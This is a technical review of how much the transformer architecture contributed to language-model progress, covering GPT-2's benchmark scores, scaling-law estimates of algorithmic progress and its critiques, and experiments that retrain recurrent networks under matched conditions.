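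Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They kept its architecture but used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, enlarged the batches from 256 passages to about 8,000, trained for longer, and hid different words each time a passage came up. They also dropped the task of judging whether one text follows another, and scores stayed the same or rose slightly, which contradicts BERT's ablation. Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have removed the task but kept feeding the model paired fragments, which are less useful without it.

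Yang and colleagues report development-set scores on eight GLUE tasks, which average 84.1 for BERT-Large and 88.9 for RoBERTa. Better training on more text, with the same architecture, added 4.9 points (before rounding), almost as much as the change from LSTM to transformer added in GPT's ablation. The two gains are only roughly comparable because they come from different ranges of the scale, and a point is presumably harder to gain near the top.

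XLNet changed both the pretraining task and the architecture. When BERT fills in "New" and "York" in the same sentence, it predicts each word independently of the other. XLNet predicts the chosen words one after another in a random order, so it can use "New" when it predicts "York" while keeping context from both sides. It also adds Transformer-XL's memory and relative positions. Trained on BERT's text with BERT's settings, XLNet averaged 87.0 on the eight tasks, against 85.3 for the best of three BERT variants. Much more text and longer training raised the average to 89.2. The full run used 512 Google TPU chips for five and a half days and processed sixteen times as many passages as BERT's.

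Yang and colleagues also used small models to test the Transformer-XL design separately from the new pretraining task. The design raised the score on finding answers in passages from 76.3 to 79.6, but it raised accuracy on inference between sentences only from 84.3 to 84.9, and accuracy on film reviews fell slightly. GLUE's inputs are single sentences or pairs of sentences, which are too short for a longer memory to help much.

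The last part of the GLUE rise is also slightly exaggerated because GPT's and BERT's scores came from single models, while Yang and colleagues mark XLNet's and RoBERTa's leaderboard entries as ensembles.

### GPT-2's scores on the language-modeling corpora

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, a context of 1,024 tokens and the same basic design as GPT. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it and three smaller versions on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then tested the pretrained models on the older standard benchmarks with no further training. The previous records in the table come from their paper. The last row is LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage when the last sentence alone is not enough.

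| Corpus | Previous record | 117 million | 345 million | 762 million | 1,542 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 (perplexity) | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |
| enwik8 (bits per character) | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
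| text8 (bits per character) | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |

The largest GPT-2 model beat every listed record except the one on One Billion Word. Adding its scores to the record series would create new jumps, including one of 0.26 nats on Penn Treebank, where the transformer had made no visible difference. But the earlier models in the series were trained only on each benchmark's own training text.

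GPT-2 scores about the same on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 because they share their test articles. It beats the record by 0.76 nats on WikiText-2 but by only 0.05 nats on WikiText-103, where rival models had about fifty times as much training text. Nearly all of its apparent lead on WikiText-2 therefore comes from the rivals' lack of data. On WikiText-103, GPT-2 needed six times as many parameters as Transformer-XL for its small lead, although Radford and colleagues had removed all Wikipedia pages from its training data.

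Tokenization complicates the comparison further. GPT-2 predicts pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, while the records on most of these corpora count whole words. Radford and colleagues added up the loss over all pieces and divided by the number of words:

$$\text{perplexity per word}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N_{\text{words}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{pieces}}}\log p_i\right)$$

Suppose 100 words are split into 130 pieces and a model's average loss is 2.5 nats per piece. Its loss per word is then 3.25 nats, which gives a perplexity of 25.8. The perplexity per piece is only 12.2, which would be misleading next to per-word results. Converting to loss per word removes the advantage of predicting shorter units, but it doesn't correct for differences in training text. A model trained on the benchmark corpus learns the patterns left by preprocessing, such as detached punctuation and the "unknown"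 marker, whereas GPT-2 was trained on WebText, where that marker occurs only 26 times.

To compensate, Radford and colleagues wrote programs that turn the processed text back into something closer to ordinary writing. This lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, which is more than its lead on WikiText-103, so it would probably have missed the record there without the conversion.

On One Billion Word, GPT-2 was 0.66 nats worse than Transformer-XL. Radford and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the corpus and its shuffled sentences. Models trained on the corpus had seen plenty of news text in the same form as the test set, so GPT-2's training on outside text gave it less of an advantage than on smaller corpora. Because the sentences were shuffled, its ability to use a thousand tokens of context was useless or even harmful. A transformer holds the record on this benchmark too,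 so GPT-2's poor result reflects the mismatch between its training text and the test text rather than a weakness of the architecture.

Memorised test text explains little of GPT-2's success. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in a benchmark's test set also occur in WebText, while 5.9% occur in the benchmark's own training set. For One Billion Word the shares were 3.8% and 13.2%, so models trained on that benchmark had more opportunity to memorise test text than GPT-2 did.

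Pretraining on web text did not make a transformer better at every benchmark, and results often depended heavily on model size. The 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about as large as the original GPT, missed the record on Penn Treebank, WikiText-103, One Billion Word and both character-level corpora. Even the largest version scored only 5 BLEU on WMT 2014 English-to-French translation, where transformers trained for the task had passed 40. Its training set, WebText, contained about 10 megabytes of French.

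GPT-2's scores reflect the combined effect of a transformer, training text from outside the benchmarks, and a large model. Radford and colleagues did not train an LSTM on WebText for comparison, so their results show what the combination could do by early 2019, but not how much a recurrent network of the same size would have gained from the same 40 gigabytes of text.

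## Statistical tests on hundreds of language models

Each benchmark's series of record results includes only a handful of models, so one unusual paper can change the trend. To measure progress more broadly, Ho and colleagues pooled 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found no strong evidence that progress sped up drastically in any year around the transformer's arrival, though their test could have missed a moderate change. They also estimated a one-time gain from the transformer worth about two years of algorithmic progress. That estimate is less certain than it looks because several other things changed along with the architecture.

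### A scaling law that improves with time

The dataset covers WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models and kept those with a known test perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training-set size. They excluded models with a neural cache and models designed by automated search, among others, because they expected these to scale differently.

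They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training text:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss in nats per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training set. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from limited training text. Together they make up the reducible loss. The constants $A$ and $B$ scale these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

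Better algorithms enter the equation as growth in the effective size of the model and the dataset:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the model's publication date in years, $Y_0$ is a fixed reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are yearly rates of progress. If $\beta'$ were 0.7, the same text would be worth twice as much to a model published a year later. Replacing $N$ and $D$ with their effective values gives the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted:

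$$L=E+A\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha}+B\,D_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

For a fixed $N$ and $D$, the last two terms shrink at yearly rates of $\alpha_{\text{year}}=\alpha\alpha'$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}=\beta\beta'$. In the preferred version, each benchmark has its own $A$ and $B$, but all three share exponents and rates of progress. $E$ is zero, so the reducible loss is the whole loss. This version accounted for about 91% of the variation among models held out from the fit.

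Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so the rate of progress in compute is the sum of the two yearly rates. The fitted values are $\beta_{\text{year}}=0.038$ and $\beta=0.030$, which give $\beta'=1.27$, while $\alpha'$ is close to zero. The time in which algorithms halve the compute needed for a given loss is then

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{\alpha'+\beta'}\approx\frac{0.69}{1.25}=0.55\text{ years, or 6.6 months}$$

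When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to random resamples of the data, the median halving time for the compute needed was 6.1 months. Pooling the estimates from different forms of the equation gave 7.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The compute needed falls threefold a year if the halving time is 7.5 months, more than 100-fold if it is 1.7 months, and about 1.4-fold if it is 22.5 months.

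### Did progress speed up after 2017?

Ho and colleagues tested for a change in slope by allowing one rate of progress before a cutoff date and another after it, with cutoffs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The median estimate showed faster progress after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that this was not strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

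People who think the transformer broke the trend can cite the fact that the difference is clearest with a cutoff in 2017, the year the transformer was published. People who think progress was smooth can reply that a lasting acceleration should also be clear with a 2018 cutoff, where the difference was slight. One of the five cutoffs might also stand out by chance, especially since there are few models from before 2017.

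The timing favours the second view. The earliest transformer language model in the dataset is Baevski and Auli's, from September 2018. All the progress in the first twenty months after the 2017 cutoff therefore came from other architectures, including the better-regularised LSTMs that lowered the Penn Treebank record. If transformers had caused the acceleration, a cutoff in 2018 or 2019 should have separated slow years from fast ones better than 2017 did.

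However, comparing rates of progress is a poor way to detect a one-time gain, because such a gain can be large without making later progress any faster. On WikiText-103, the record perplexity fell sharply in late 2018, and progress afterwards was slower than before.

### The transformer's one-time gain

To estimate a one-time gain, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a constant:

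$$L_{\text{transformer}}=\sigma(\gamma)\left(\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}\right),\qquad \sigma(\gamma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

The function $\sigma$ always lies between 0 and 1, so this version allows transformers to be better than other models but not worse. With 103 transformers and 127 other models, the median estimate was a 5.4% lower reducible loss for transformers (90% interval 3.8% to 6.9%).

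The 5.4% gain is moderate in nats. The best recurrent model on WikiText-103 without adaptation to the test text had a loss of about 3.5, so the gain there would be 0.19 nats. Transformer-XL beat a recurrent network of equal size by 0.32 nats on the same benchmark. On Penn Treebank, 5.4% would be about 0.2 nats, but the first competitive transformer gained almost nothing over comparable LSTMs. The equation applies one percentage to all three benchmarks, so it probably averages a large advantage on WikiText-103 with a small one on Penn Treebank.

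The compute-equivalent gain expresses this percentage as the multiple of training compute that an older method would need to match the newer one. Ho and colleagues predicted the loss of a transformer and of a non-transformer with the same $N$ and $D$, then calculated how much smaller the transformer's $N$ and $D$ could be while still matching the non-transformer's loss. Their estimates rose between the March 2024 preprint and the NeurIPS conference version, for which they rechecked the data and corrected errors.

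| Version | Reduction in reducible loss | Gain at $10^{25}$ operations | Gain at $10^{22}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint (95% intervals) | 4.6% (3.0 to 7.0) | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 6.6 (3.2 to 28.2) |
| NeurIPS (90% intervals) | 5.4% (3.8 to 6.9) | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) | 8.4 (4.2 to 19.5) |

The main estimate of 9.6 is for the largest training runs at the time of the paper. About 90% of the models with known compute used less than $1.1\times10^{22}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates almost a thousandfold beyond most of the data. It is much lower than the 61-fold gain estimated for translation, but that gain also includes three years of other advances. Most other forms of the equation gave results close to 9.6, but three gave notably larger ones.

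A 5.4% reduction in loss is worth so much compute because, in the fitted equation, loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If developers increase $N$ and $D$ in the best proportion and $E$ is zero, the loss is proportional to $C^{-c}$, where $C$ is compute and $c=\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The compute-equivalent gain $k$ is then

$$k=(1-0.054)^{-1/c}$$

The exponents in the main fit are 0.083 and 0.030, so $c$ is 0.022 and $k$ is about 12, fairly close to the published 9.6. But Ho and colleagues took their scaling law from experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, which gave exponents of around 0.3. With those values, $c$ is 0.15 and $k$ is only 1.4 for the same reduction in loss. This is not an alternative estimate, because a fit with steeper exponents would probably change the 5.4% as well, but it shows that the gain in compute depends heavily on exponents that the data do not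 determine well.

### How the gain becomes two years

Ho and colleagues converted the gain into years by comparing it with all algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023, which they put at a factor of about 20,000. Successive gains multiply, so the comparison uses logarithms:

$$\frac{\log 9.6}{\log 20{,}000}\approx 0.23,\qquad 0.23\times 9\text{ years}\approx 2.1\text{ years}$$

Ho and colleagues describe the result as "nearly two years". That wording dates from their preprint, where a gain of 7 gave 20% of the total, or 1.8 years. The revised gain gives slightly more than two years, and its interval of 4.3 to 34.5 corresponds to 1.3 to 3.2 years.

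The true uncertainty is wider, because the factor of 20,000 is an extrapolation. It assumes that the 7.5-month halving time held for nine years, and no pair of models in the dataset shows an efficiency gain anywhere near that size. A 9.6-fold gain equals 3.3 halvings of the compute needed, which would take half a year at one end of the 90% interval for the halving time and six years at the other.

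The estimate in years is still less sensitive to the exponents than the estimate in compute. Smaller exponents inflate the compute value of both the transformer and a typical year's progress, so much of the error cancels. The estimate in years can also be made without using compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, or 0.105 nats, so the transformer's gain of 0.19 nats on WikiText-103 equals 1.8 years of progress.

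These years of algorithmic progress can't be compared directly with the jumps in the record series, which were mostly about a year, because records improve through larger models and more data as well as better algorithms. The same gain therefore equals fewer years of progress in records than of algorithmic progress.

### Dividing the credit between scale and algorithms

In a separate analysis, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one improves the result.

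Suppose perplexity falls from 50 to 20 when a model becomes larger and its algorithms improve. The larger size alone would have lowered it to 28, and the better algorithms alone to 44. If size is counted first, it contributes 22 points and algorithms the remaining 8. If algorithms are counted first, they contribute 6 points and size the remaining 24. Averaged over both orders, size contributes 23 points and algorithms 7, so size accounts for 77% of the drop.

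The next table gives some of the published results. It leaves out parameter efficiency, which was almost always 0%. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Comparison | More parameters | More data | More efficient use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| 2016 LSTM to 2018 transformer | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
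| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

Ho and colleagues calculated these shares with their main equation, which has no term for transformers and assigns the same efficiency to every model from the same date. The 17.9% in the row from the LSTM to the transformer, Baevski and Auli's model, is therefore an estimate of about two years of ordinary progress, and it doesn't show that the architecture mattered little. An LSTM published on the same day with the same $N$ and $D$ would have received the same share.

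The 82.6% for parameters is doubtful too, because it treats all parameters alike. Rae and colleagues' LSTM had more than twice as many parameters as Baevski and Auli's transformer but did much worse on WikiText-103. Most of the LSTM's parameters were in word vectors. If a transformer makes it practical to put more parameters into the layers that process context, some of the credit given to parameters belongs to the architecture. Ho and colleagues similarly note that their estimate of the transformer's gain may be too low if the architecture made large increases in compute more productive.

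### A smooth trend or a new architecture?

The main equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant exponential rate, so it cannot by itself reveal a break. Ho and colleagues also tried other forms, and their errors allow a rough comparison between gradual progress and a change of architecture. They fitted each form to all but one of the language models, predicted the loss of the one left out, and repeated this for every model. The table gives the lowest average squared error for each of four forms.

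| What the equation includes | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size and data only | 0.063 |
| Separate exponents for transformers | 0.057 |
| Smooth improvement over time | 0.047 |
| Both | 0.044 |

Adding a smooth time trend improves the predictions much more than distinguishing transformers from other models. This fits a pattern of many gradual improvements, with the transformer among the larger ones. Including both gives the lowest error, although Ho and colleagues state in their text that their main equation did better than the version with separate exponents. The difference is small, and the table has no margins of error. Transformers also became more common over time, so the time trend may include some of the improvement they caused.

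An error of 0.047 means that predictions typically miss by about 0.22 nats, slightly more than the estimated effect of the transformer. A fit to hundreds of models can still detect an effect of this size if the errors are random, but not reliably if they differ systematically between transformers and earlier models. There are several reasons to expect that they do.

Scale is the most obvious confounder. Developers enlarged their models in the same years they adopted new methods, and Ho and colleagues warn that this makes the contributions of scale and new methods hard to separate. They recommend experiments that measure the effects of individual innovations.

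Tokenization also differs, since many transformers predict pieces of words while most earlier models on these benchmarks predict whole words. On Penn Treebank, switching an otherwise similar LSTM to word pieces lowered its loss by 0.39 nats, twice the estimated effect of the transformer. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size, their halving time hardly changed, at 5.5 months, but they report no such check for the transformer's gain.

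They did not control for context length either. By their rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Some of the drop from longer contexts should be credited to the transformer, which uses distant text better than an LSTM does. Testing procedures also contributed, such as the overlapping blocks that lowered Baevski and Auli's loss by 0.07 nats without retraining.

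The equation also does not account for repeated passes over the training data. $D$ is the size of the training set, so AWD-LSTM has the same $D$ for 750 passes over Penn Treebank as for one. The compute in the equation can therefore be hundreds of times smaller than what developers used. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes in various ways, the median halving time ranged from 1.7 to 5.8 months, with very wide intervals.

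The most direct way to test whether the trend depends on transformers is to leave them out. Ho and colleagues did this in the preprint and got a halving time of 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months for the full dataset. But with only about half the models left, the estimate is too uncertain to show whether algorithms improved as fast without transformers. The 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, where a negative value means that algorithms were getting worse. In the published version, the 90% interval was −11.7 to 8.0 months.

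### Differences between developers

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, made the more basic objection that the equation assumes all developers have the same algorithms at any given time, although some developers clearly have better ones. If developers choose how much compute or data to use based partly on how good their algorithms are, the fitted exponents and the estimated rate of progress will be wrong.

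To show this, Whitfill added a term for each model's deviation from the average, here for the use of data:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)+\varepsilon}$$

A positive $\varepsilon$ means better algorithms than is typical for that date. Suppose that developers with better algorithms also tend to have larger datasets. Their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the fit includes dataset size and not algorithm quality, so it attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and overestimates $\beta$. The estimated rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, is therefore too low.

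The bias reverses if developers with weaker algorithms use more data to compensate. Large datasets then appear less useful than they are, so the estimate of $\beta$ is too low and progress appears faster than it was. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible. The developers with the best data pipelines may also know the most about algorithms, but a developer with a strong lead in algorithms may have little reason to pay for more data.

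Whitfill then simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Biases this large would matter, though their exact size depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the scaling exponent $\beta$ at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' preprint put it at 0.04. If selection explained the whole gap, they would have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and a halving time of 7.5 months would become more than five and a half years. Whitfill presents this as a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues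 had already suggested one such reason, that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with small and large exponents have similar slopes.

Anson Ho, replying in a newsletter from Epoch AI, the research group behind the original paper, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho accepted that the assumption of equal algorithms is false but still thought the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, because different methods and some individual cases suggest rates in that range. This only partly answers the objection, since most of those estimates also come from observing published models and could share the same bias. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year also includes better data and training after the main run, so it covers more than the 2024 paper's estimate.

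More recent data support the premise that developers differ in efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, allowing each developer a separate level of efficiency. They found clear differences between developers, although compute explained 80 to 90% of the variation in performance among the best models. Their data begin long after the transformer became dominant, so they cannot show the direction of any bias in 2017 and 2018.

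The objection also applies to the transformer's estimated gain, though Whitfill does not discuss that case. Developers chose whether to use a transformer, and those who adopted it early may also have been better at training models or had more computing power. Part of the gain attributed to the architecture would then be due to their skill. To address the problem, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm or the amount of compute.

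## Older architectures retrained under matched conditions

Several teams have retrained older architectures with the same data, model size and tuning as transformers. This removes most of the transformer's lead in average prediction error, and all of it in the largest tests. Transformers still train faster than unmodified recurrent networks and are still much better at retrieving details from earlier in a text.

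### Recurrent networks with better tuning and longer training

An ordinary LSTM starts from the same vector for a word in every context. Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019), in *Mogrifier LSTM*, let the current input $x$ and the network's previous output $h$ adjust each other before the usual LSTM equations apply:

$$x^i=2\sigma(Q^ih^{i-1})\odot x^{i-2}\ \text{ for odd } i,\qquad h^i=2\sigma(R^ix^{i-1})\odot h^{i-2}\ \text{ for even } i$$

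The sequences start from $x^{-1}=x$ and $h^0=h$, and $Q^i$ and $R^i$ are learned matrices. Because $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, each round multiplies every number in one vector by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the other vector. After a passage about rivers, for example, the network could weaken the parts of the vector for "bank" that relate to money. Five or six rounds worked best.

On Penn Treebank, the Mogrifier reached a perplexity of 51.0, compared with 54.6 for an ordinary LSTM tuned the same way and 54.5 for Transformer-XL. Averaging the Mogrifier's predictions over 200 random dropout patterns produced the record of 50.1. On WikiText-2, the Mogrifier reached 56.6, compared with 60.1 for the LSTM.

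The character-level file enwik8 was harder for recurrent networks. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (Melis, 2022) revisited it, training for longer and using a slightly altered cell. The table gives bits per character for models with 41 to 48 million parameters.

| Model | Date | Fixed weights | Dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Mar 2018 | 1.232 | |
| 12-layer transformer | Aug 2018 | 1.11 | |
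| 12-layer Transformer-XL | Jan 2019 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| LSTM, retuned | Sept 2019 | 1.195 | 1.051 |
| Mogrifier LSTM | Sept 2019 | 1.146 | 1.012 |
| Mogrifier LSTM, trained longer | Nov 2022 | 1.094 | 0.969 |
| The same with an altered cell | Nov 2022 | 1.071 | 0.968 |

With fixed weights, the 2019 Mogrifier trailed Transformer-XL by 0.09 bits, but the two were level when both used dynamic evaluation. This suggests that the recurrent network's remaining weakness was in using earlier text, since dynamic evaluation gives the network a second way to use it. The Mogrifier's mutual gating doesn't address that weakness, since Melis and colleagues found that the model's advantage over the LSTM was the same when both read isolated sentences.

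Longer training contributed the most to the later improvement. Melis estimated that making 200 passes over the corpus instead of 29 lowered the validation score by about 0.035 bits. The altered cell contributed another 0.022, and the combination of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and better starting values for the forget gate contributed 0.016. A version with 96 million parameters scored 0.935 with dynamic evaluation, slightly better than the 0.940 of a Transformer-XL almost three times its size.

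However, neither paper retrained the transformers. Both took the transformer scores from other teams, who had often not tried dynamic evaluation. Transformers had also improved by 2022. Longformer, a 2020 design, scored 1.00 bits with fixed weights and 41 million parameters, 0.07 bits better than the best recurrent network of that size.

### One attention head added to an LSTM

Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, added a single attention head to an LSTM. The network had four LSTM layers of 1,024 units and a wide feed-forward layer like the transformer's. The attention head, in the second-last layer, could draw on the previous 5,000 characters. To reduce computation, Merity used a full matrix multiplication only for the query.

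This network scored 1.076 on enwik8 with 52 million parameters, close to the 1.06 of the 12-layer Transformer-XL. It needed 25 passes of 30 minutes each, or about half a day, on one Nvidia Titan V graphics card. The small transformers with adaptive attention span scored 1.02 after two to three days on eight GPUs. Adding an attention head to every LSTM layer improved its score only to 1.068 and more than doubled the time per pass.

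Merity argued that research effort may have contributed as much as architecture to the transformer's success. If nobody had published the transformer, researchers would have spent those years improving something else. Successful architectures also attract more engineering work. By 2019 there was still no fast, widely supported LSTM implementation with layer normalization, so anyone who wanted to try that combination had to write their own or accept slow training. Merity concluded that the field had abandoned the alternatives too quickly, not that transformers were useless.

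The experiment only partly supports this argument. It shows that a recurrent network could come close to the transformers of its time on very little hardware. But without its attention head, the same network scored 1.330. Merity did not retune it after removing the head, so the 0.25-bit difference probably exaggerates the benefit of attention. The network with attention was still about 0.12 bits better than the retuned LSTM, which scored 1.195, and that is most of the LSTM's deficit to Transformer-XL. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was therefore responsible for much of the result, though a single head was nearly enough to match the transformers of the time.

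### A feed-forward network from 2003

A model could also get a respectable score without recurrence. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (Sun and Iyyer, 2021) revived a design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2003. The design joins the vectors of the last few words end to end and passes them through a feed-forward network to predict the next word. It has no running memory or attention.

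"Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models" (Sun and Iyyer, 2021) compares the 2003 feed-forward model of Bengio et al., a modernised version of it and a transformer, all trained on WikiText-103. The modernised version had 16 layers and concatenated the vectors of the last 15 words. It summarised earlier words in a few extra vectors, each a weighted sum with learned weights.

| Model | Parameters | Validation perplexity |
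|---|---|---|
| Original design | 32 million | 216.0 |
| Original design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 |
| Modernised, 1 layer | 123 million | 52.8 |
| Modernised, 4 layers | 128 million | 38.3 |
| Modernised, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 148 million | 25.0 |

The modernised network closed 89% of the gap in nats between the 2003 design and the transformer. Its perplexity of 31.7 is close to the 32.0 of the quasi-recurrent network of about the same size that held the plain record on this corpus in March 2018. Much of the apparent architectural progress since 2003 therefore came from depth, size and training methods that suit many kinds of network.

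Sun and Iyyer then changed one feature of the 16-layer version at a time:

| Change | Validation perplexity | Increase in nats |
|---|---|---|
| No residual connections | 660.0 | 3.04 |
| Plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimizer | 418.5 | 2.58 |
| No summary of earlier words | 41.9 | 0.28 |
| Simple average as the summary | 37.7 | 0.17 |
| No layer normalization | 33.0 | 0.04 |

The first two versions did worse than the tiny original, so their training evidently failed. These results show that a deep network needs residual connections and a good optimizer, but they don't measure how much each contributes to a network that trains properly.

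Both designs were then trained without the summary vectors, on between 3 and 50 words of context, to find where the transformer's remaining lead came from. The feed-forward network had the lower perplexity with fewer than about 20 words, but with more, its perplexity levelled off at around 40 while the transformer's kept falling.

Attention seems slightly worse than older methods at handling the nearest words. When Sun and Iyyer replaced the transformer's first attention layer with the 2003 method of concatenating word vectors, its perplexity fell from 25.0 to 24.1. Restricting that layer's attention to the previous five words worked equally well.

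### Recurrent networks with billions of parameters

The models in these experiments were small by current standards. Training a recurrent network with billions of parameters was impractical for years because each state depends on the one before it. Researchers have found two ways to address this problem.

One approach is to simplify the recurrence. An LSTM's gates normally depend on both the current word and the previous state. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removed the gates' dependence on the previous state in both the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative introduced in 2014. The gates can then be computed for all words at once, and the remaining recurrence is simple enough to compute in parallel. The paper reports that these minimal versions rival modern models on a range of tasks.

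The other way keeps the gates' dependence on the previous state. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treated all the states in a passage as unknowns in one large system of equations, $h_l=f(h_{l-1},x_l)$ for every position $l$. They solved it with Newton's method, which starts with a guess for all the states, approximates the equations by linear ones around that guess, solves the linear system in parallel and repeats with the improved guess. Three rounds were enough for their models, and the method ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step calculation.

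Newton's method would take far too much computation with a full LSTM, because it would require multiplying huge matrices. Danieli and colleagues therefore made each memory unit depend only on its own past value and used later feed-forward layers to mix information between units. They trained these simplified LSTMs and GRUs alongside transformers at matched sizes.

In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary GRU without such shortcuts. They trained every model in their comparison on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Their own design, also called M²RNN, replaces the GRU's list of memory values with much larger matrices. The table gives perplexities, which are comparable only within each experiment.

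| Experiment | Parameters | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danieli and colleagues, simplified LSTM | 7 billion | 9.16 | 9.55 |
| Danieli and colleagues, simplified GRU | 7 billion | 9.19 | 9.55 |
| Mishra and colleagues, GRU | 410 million | 25.80 | 23.32 |
| Mishra and colleagues, GRU | 7 billion, 1.1 billion active | 14.80 | 14.94 |
| Mishra and colleagues, M²RNN | 410 million | 22.92 | 23.32 |
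| Mishra and colleagues, M²RNN | 7 billion, 1.1 billion active | 13.80 | 14.94 |

At 400 million parameters, the simplified LSTM and GRU also performed worse than the transformer, with perplexities of about 18.5 against 17.0. In both experiments, the older designs were worse than the transformer at the smaller size and equal or slightly better at the larger one. Two sizes and one set of training settings are not enough to establish a trend. That would require fitting scaling exponents for each design.

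The GRU comparison is especially informative because Mishra and colleagues used both the GRU and the transformer as baselines for their own model, so they had no stake in which did better. The GRU was 0.10 nats behind the transformer at 410 million parameters and 0.01 nats ahead at 7 billion. The team did not tune the learning rate separately for each design, so either could have done better with its own settings.

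The largest comparison covers xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM with a matrix-valued memory. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. But among models of the best size for their budget, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss. xLSTM had the advantage because it needed less compute to process the 8,192-token passages, which left enough for a larger model.

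### What an LSTM could have achieved in 2017

Some of the ingredients in these experiments existed when the transformer appeared, and others did not.

| Ingredient | Available by mid-2017? |
|---|---|
| Automated tuning and longer training | Yes |
| Residual connections, layer normalization, Adam | Yes |
| Attention to stored LSTM states | Yes, for example in the neural cache |
| The Mogrifier's mutual gating | No, but it required no new hardware or software |
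| Newton's method for training recurrent networks in parallel | No |
| Large matrix-valued memories that run fast on GPUs | No |

The enwik8 results allow a rough estimate of how much the ordinary LSTM could have gained from better training alone. Retuning improved its score from 1.232 to 1.195. If longer training had helped it as much as it helped the Mogrifier, it would have reached about 1.16, reducing its gap to the 12-layer transformer of August 2018 from 0.12 bits to 0.05. Training for that long would have been feasible, since 200 passes at AWD-LSTM's speed would take about eight days on one GPU.

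Therefore, more than half of the transformer's initial lead on enwik8 at equal size probably came from training methods that could also have been applied to an LSTM. Adding one attention head to the LSTM would have closed the remaining gap, judging by Merity's result. In translation, RNMT+ had already matched the transformer in 2018 by combining LSTMs with attention and the newer training techniques.

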